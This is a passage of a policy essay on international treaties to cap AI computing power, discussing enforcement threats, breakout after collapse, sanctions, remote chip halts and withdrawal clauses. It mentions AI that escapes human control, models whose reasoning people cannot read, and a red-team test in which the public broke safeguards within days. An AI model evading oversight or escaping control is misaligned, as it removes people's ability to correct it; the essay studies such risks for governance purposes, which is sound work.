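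Carrying out the threat would also leave China a weaker competitor. Davidson reports that in 2040 the plan gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, but gives the United States 80% of the reserves and China 8%. China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Companies would fight far harder against the destruction of nearly everything they owned.

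Davidson's possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that alarms would be hard to interpret. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows the other can detect one. A dangerous advance in AI gives no comparable signal. Governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who often disagree, and each side would suspect the other of using an ambiguous finding as a pretext.

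According to another essay on Plan A, the weakness is the people who judge the evidence. They have to decide whether a gap in the chip records is an accounting error or the start of a secret project, and whether to believe a company's argument that its system is safe. The essay notes that in the plan's own account of how it might fail, the monitoring works but people explain away what it finds. Regulators defer to companies, officials approve weak safety arguments because they want to succeed, and a leader decides it is time to race ahead.

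The essay proposes a code of conduct for both leaders and AI systems, with commitments to tell the truth, take responsibility and repair harm. Its diagnosis is more convincing than this remedy, because a president willing to ignore an alarm would probably also ignore a pledge. It would help more to agree beforehand on the consequences of particular findings. For example, if inspectors couldn't account for 50,000 chips within ten days, the owner might have to switch off the same number elsewhere. The response could then begin without one government having to accuse another of cheating.

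### Dry tinder

Davidson's broader objection is that the chips accumulated while the deal holds would make its collapse more dangerous. Plan A lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while restraining research on algorithms.

The argument relies on AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two factors of ten, so a collapse in 2033 would make the explosion 5^2, or 25, times faster. A collapse in 2040 would make it 5^4, or about 600, times faster. If the explosion would originally have lasted a year, it would last two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

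These figures are very sensitive to the estimate. The group's range, a factor of 3.5 to 8 for each tenfold change, gives a speed-up of 12 to 64 times in 2033 and 150 to 4,100 times in 2040. The 2040 range is especially doubtful because it applies one estimate across four tenfold increases.

More computing power would also increase the number of companies and countries able to start an intelligence explosion. Companies would publish methods they weren't allowed to use, so a cheater could adopt all of them at once. A government that feared another would do this might cheat first.

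Davidson thinks the objection matters less to people who are very pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the additional chips could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

The favourable reviewer replies that safety knowledge accumulates too. In the reviewer's view, the danger depends mostly on how well people understand how to control AI by the time the explosion starts, and several years of research would improve that understanding. The reviewer adds that the explosion wouldn't automatically go as fast as possible, since people and AI systems would both have some influence over it.

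This reply works if whoever breaks the deal uses the new knowledge. Plan A's open research would make that knowledge widely available, but a government in a race might skip safety measures that slowed it down. If events took less than a day, the government would also have little time to notice that a measure had failed.

Davidson would rather start by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, whereas destroying valuable existing chips would be very unpopular. But better software leaks to hidden projects, and it may also be harder to supervise. Developers can have a large model reason in an inefficient but readable way, while a smaller model of equal ability might have to reason in a form that people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

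If a deployment cap lets owners accumulate chips they may not run, a government that withdraws could switch those chips on. Limiting the number of chips as well would give up some of the benefits of AI, but it would leave that government with far fewer to switch on.

### What becomes harder with delay

If the agreement collapses, governments might want to impose the limit again. Barnett examined 15 developments that could stop them from restraining AI and rated how easily governments could reverse each one. Some are political and reversible, such as a refusal to accept inspections or a lack of credible penalties. Others are almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model.

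These developments make each other worse. If many chips are unaccounted for and developers learn to train one model across many small clusters, inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. AI companies also gain money and political influence as they grow. If AI systems become able to do AI research, restrictions on human researchers will be much less effective.

Barnett expects no clear sign that governments are about to lose their chance. Nobody will know how many untracked chips are too many until someone uses them. Barnett therefore recommends cheap early steps, such as finding existing stockpiles, keeping chipmaking equipment in only a few countries, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power in large data centres instead of buying chips.

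These steps are worth taking even for a government that hasn't decided whether it wants a cap. If governments introduced a cap in 2027 and abandoned it in 2032, the inspectors and chip registry would still be in place, so restoring the cap might be easier than starting from nothing. But any models that had spread during the breakout would remain in use.

### Which penalties are credible?

For an ordinary violation, governments need penalties they would be willing to use. Finke assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, in which case the main penalty for cheating is damage to the cheater's reputation. That damage matters to a government that expects to keep trading and signing treaties, but much less to one that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage.

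Sanctions could hurt a small country badly. They are a less credible threat against the United States or China, because both are major markets and can veto UN Security Council measures. Sanctions also take months or years to work, while a country with idle chips could exceed its limit on AI systems within days.

Stopping chip shipments is a more credible threat because so few companies make advanced chips, and a supplier would lose sales but keep its own data centres. It would work well against a country that had to buy hardware to exceed a cap on chip stocks, but it would come too late against one that already had 800,000 idle chips. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so it could expand slowly even without imports.

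A remote halt would be fast and could be limited. If China ran AI on an additional 50,000 chips, the United States might stop 50,000 Chinese chips for a week. China would probably retaliate, but both governments could tolerate such an exchange, which makes the threat easier to believe than a threat to destroy everything. But governments don't yet have a halt mechanism that would withstand tampering by a determined state with physical control of the chips.

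Governments could also threaten to expand their own AI by as much as the government that cheats or withdraws. A rival would very likely carry out this threat because expanding would be in its own interest. The threat might deter a government that mainly wanted an advantage, but not one that wanted more AI and didn't mind if everyone else had more too.

Barnett thinks extreme cases might call for military force, but acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to use it. He argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably punish others too. This is plausible for an attack on a hidden site in a weak country. But a government considering an attack on another nuclear power would have to regard war as a greater danger than the data centre, or at least a more certain one.

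### Ending a cap lawfully

A government may want to leave because the cap has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified when success would end the agreement. The treaties mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before the goal has been met.

A country may be able to withdraw from a treaty even if the treaty has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally forbids this unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. A fundamental and unforeseen change in circumstances may also give a country grounds to withdraw. Finke suggests that this could happen if a country outside the agreement came close to building more advanced AI than the members have.

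Finke's own proposal concerns an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the computing power used for training. The parties would raise the limit in stages as they met "relaxation conditions". Finke gives most weight to whether a condition tracks the real danger, then to how much freedom it leaves governments, whether everyone can check it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

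A fixed end date for the agreement is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has fallen, and developers could spend the last year preparing to expand. A period without AI accidents is better evidence that the danger has fallen, although someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. The parties might instead wait for a joint international AI project, but any country whose participation was essential could then block the end of the agreement.

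Progress in safety would be the most accurate condition for relaxing the limit, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and no one succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, governments would have relaxed the limit too early.

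Because nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends a fixed five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out what the conditions should be. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society. Finke bases this plan on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research before they agreed on specific cuts. Unlike the convention, the plan would impose the limit at once, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

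The organisation would propose the conditions, but the governments would have to accept them. Finke expects some governments to worry about AI more than others, and wants to stop the organisation from setting rules that are too strict or too lax. If the governments still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

If the agreement expires unless all members approve an extension, any government that wants the limit to end has an advantage. It could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension, and wait. Finke mentions a partial solution, which is to require the approval of only some members to move to the next phase. The members could also agree that the existing limit stays in force until they replace it, but a government that worried about being trapped might then refuse to sign.

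Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Four months is the shortest time in which a leading data centre has been built, so members could react before a newcomer that had just obtained enough chips caught up. The notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to build advanced AI had signed.

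Four months' notice of withdrawal would suit a cap on chip stocks, because it would give the other members time to start building up their own. Under a cap on running systems, the other members could switch on their idle chips within days, so the notice would mainly give diplomats time to save the agreement. It would also give the departing country time to prepare, which is a reason to keep inspectors in its data centres until the last day.

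Finke expects the use of existing AI systems to remain unrestricted, so the proposal would need different conditions for a deployment cap. Accident records would be more useful for this kind of cap. Finke's main objection to relying on them is that a safe year with today's models reveals little about much more capable ones, but a safe year is reasonable evidence about running more copies of the same models. Governments could raise the cap by 25%, watch for accidents and job losses for six months, and then decide whether to raise it again.
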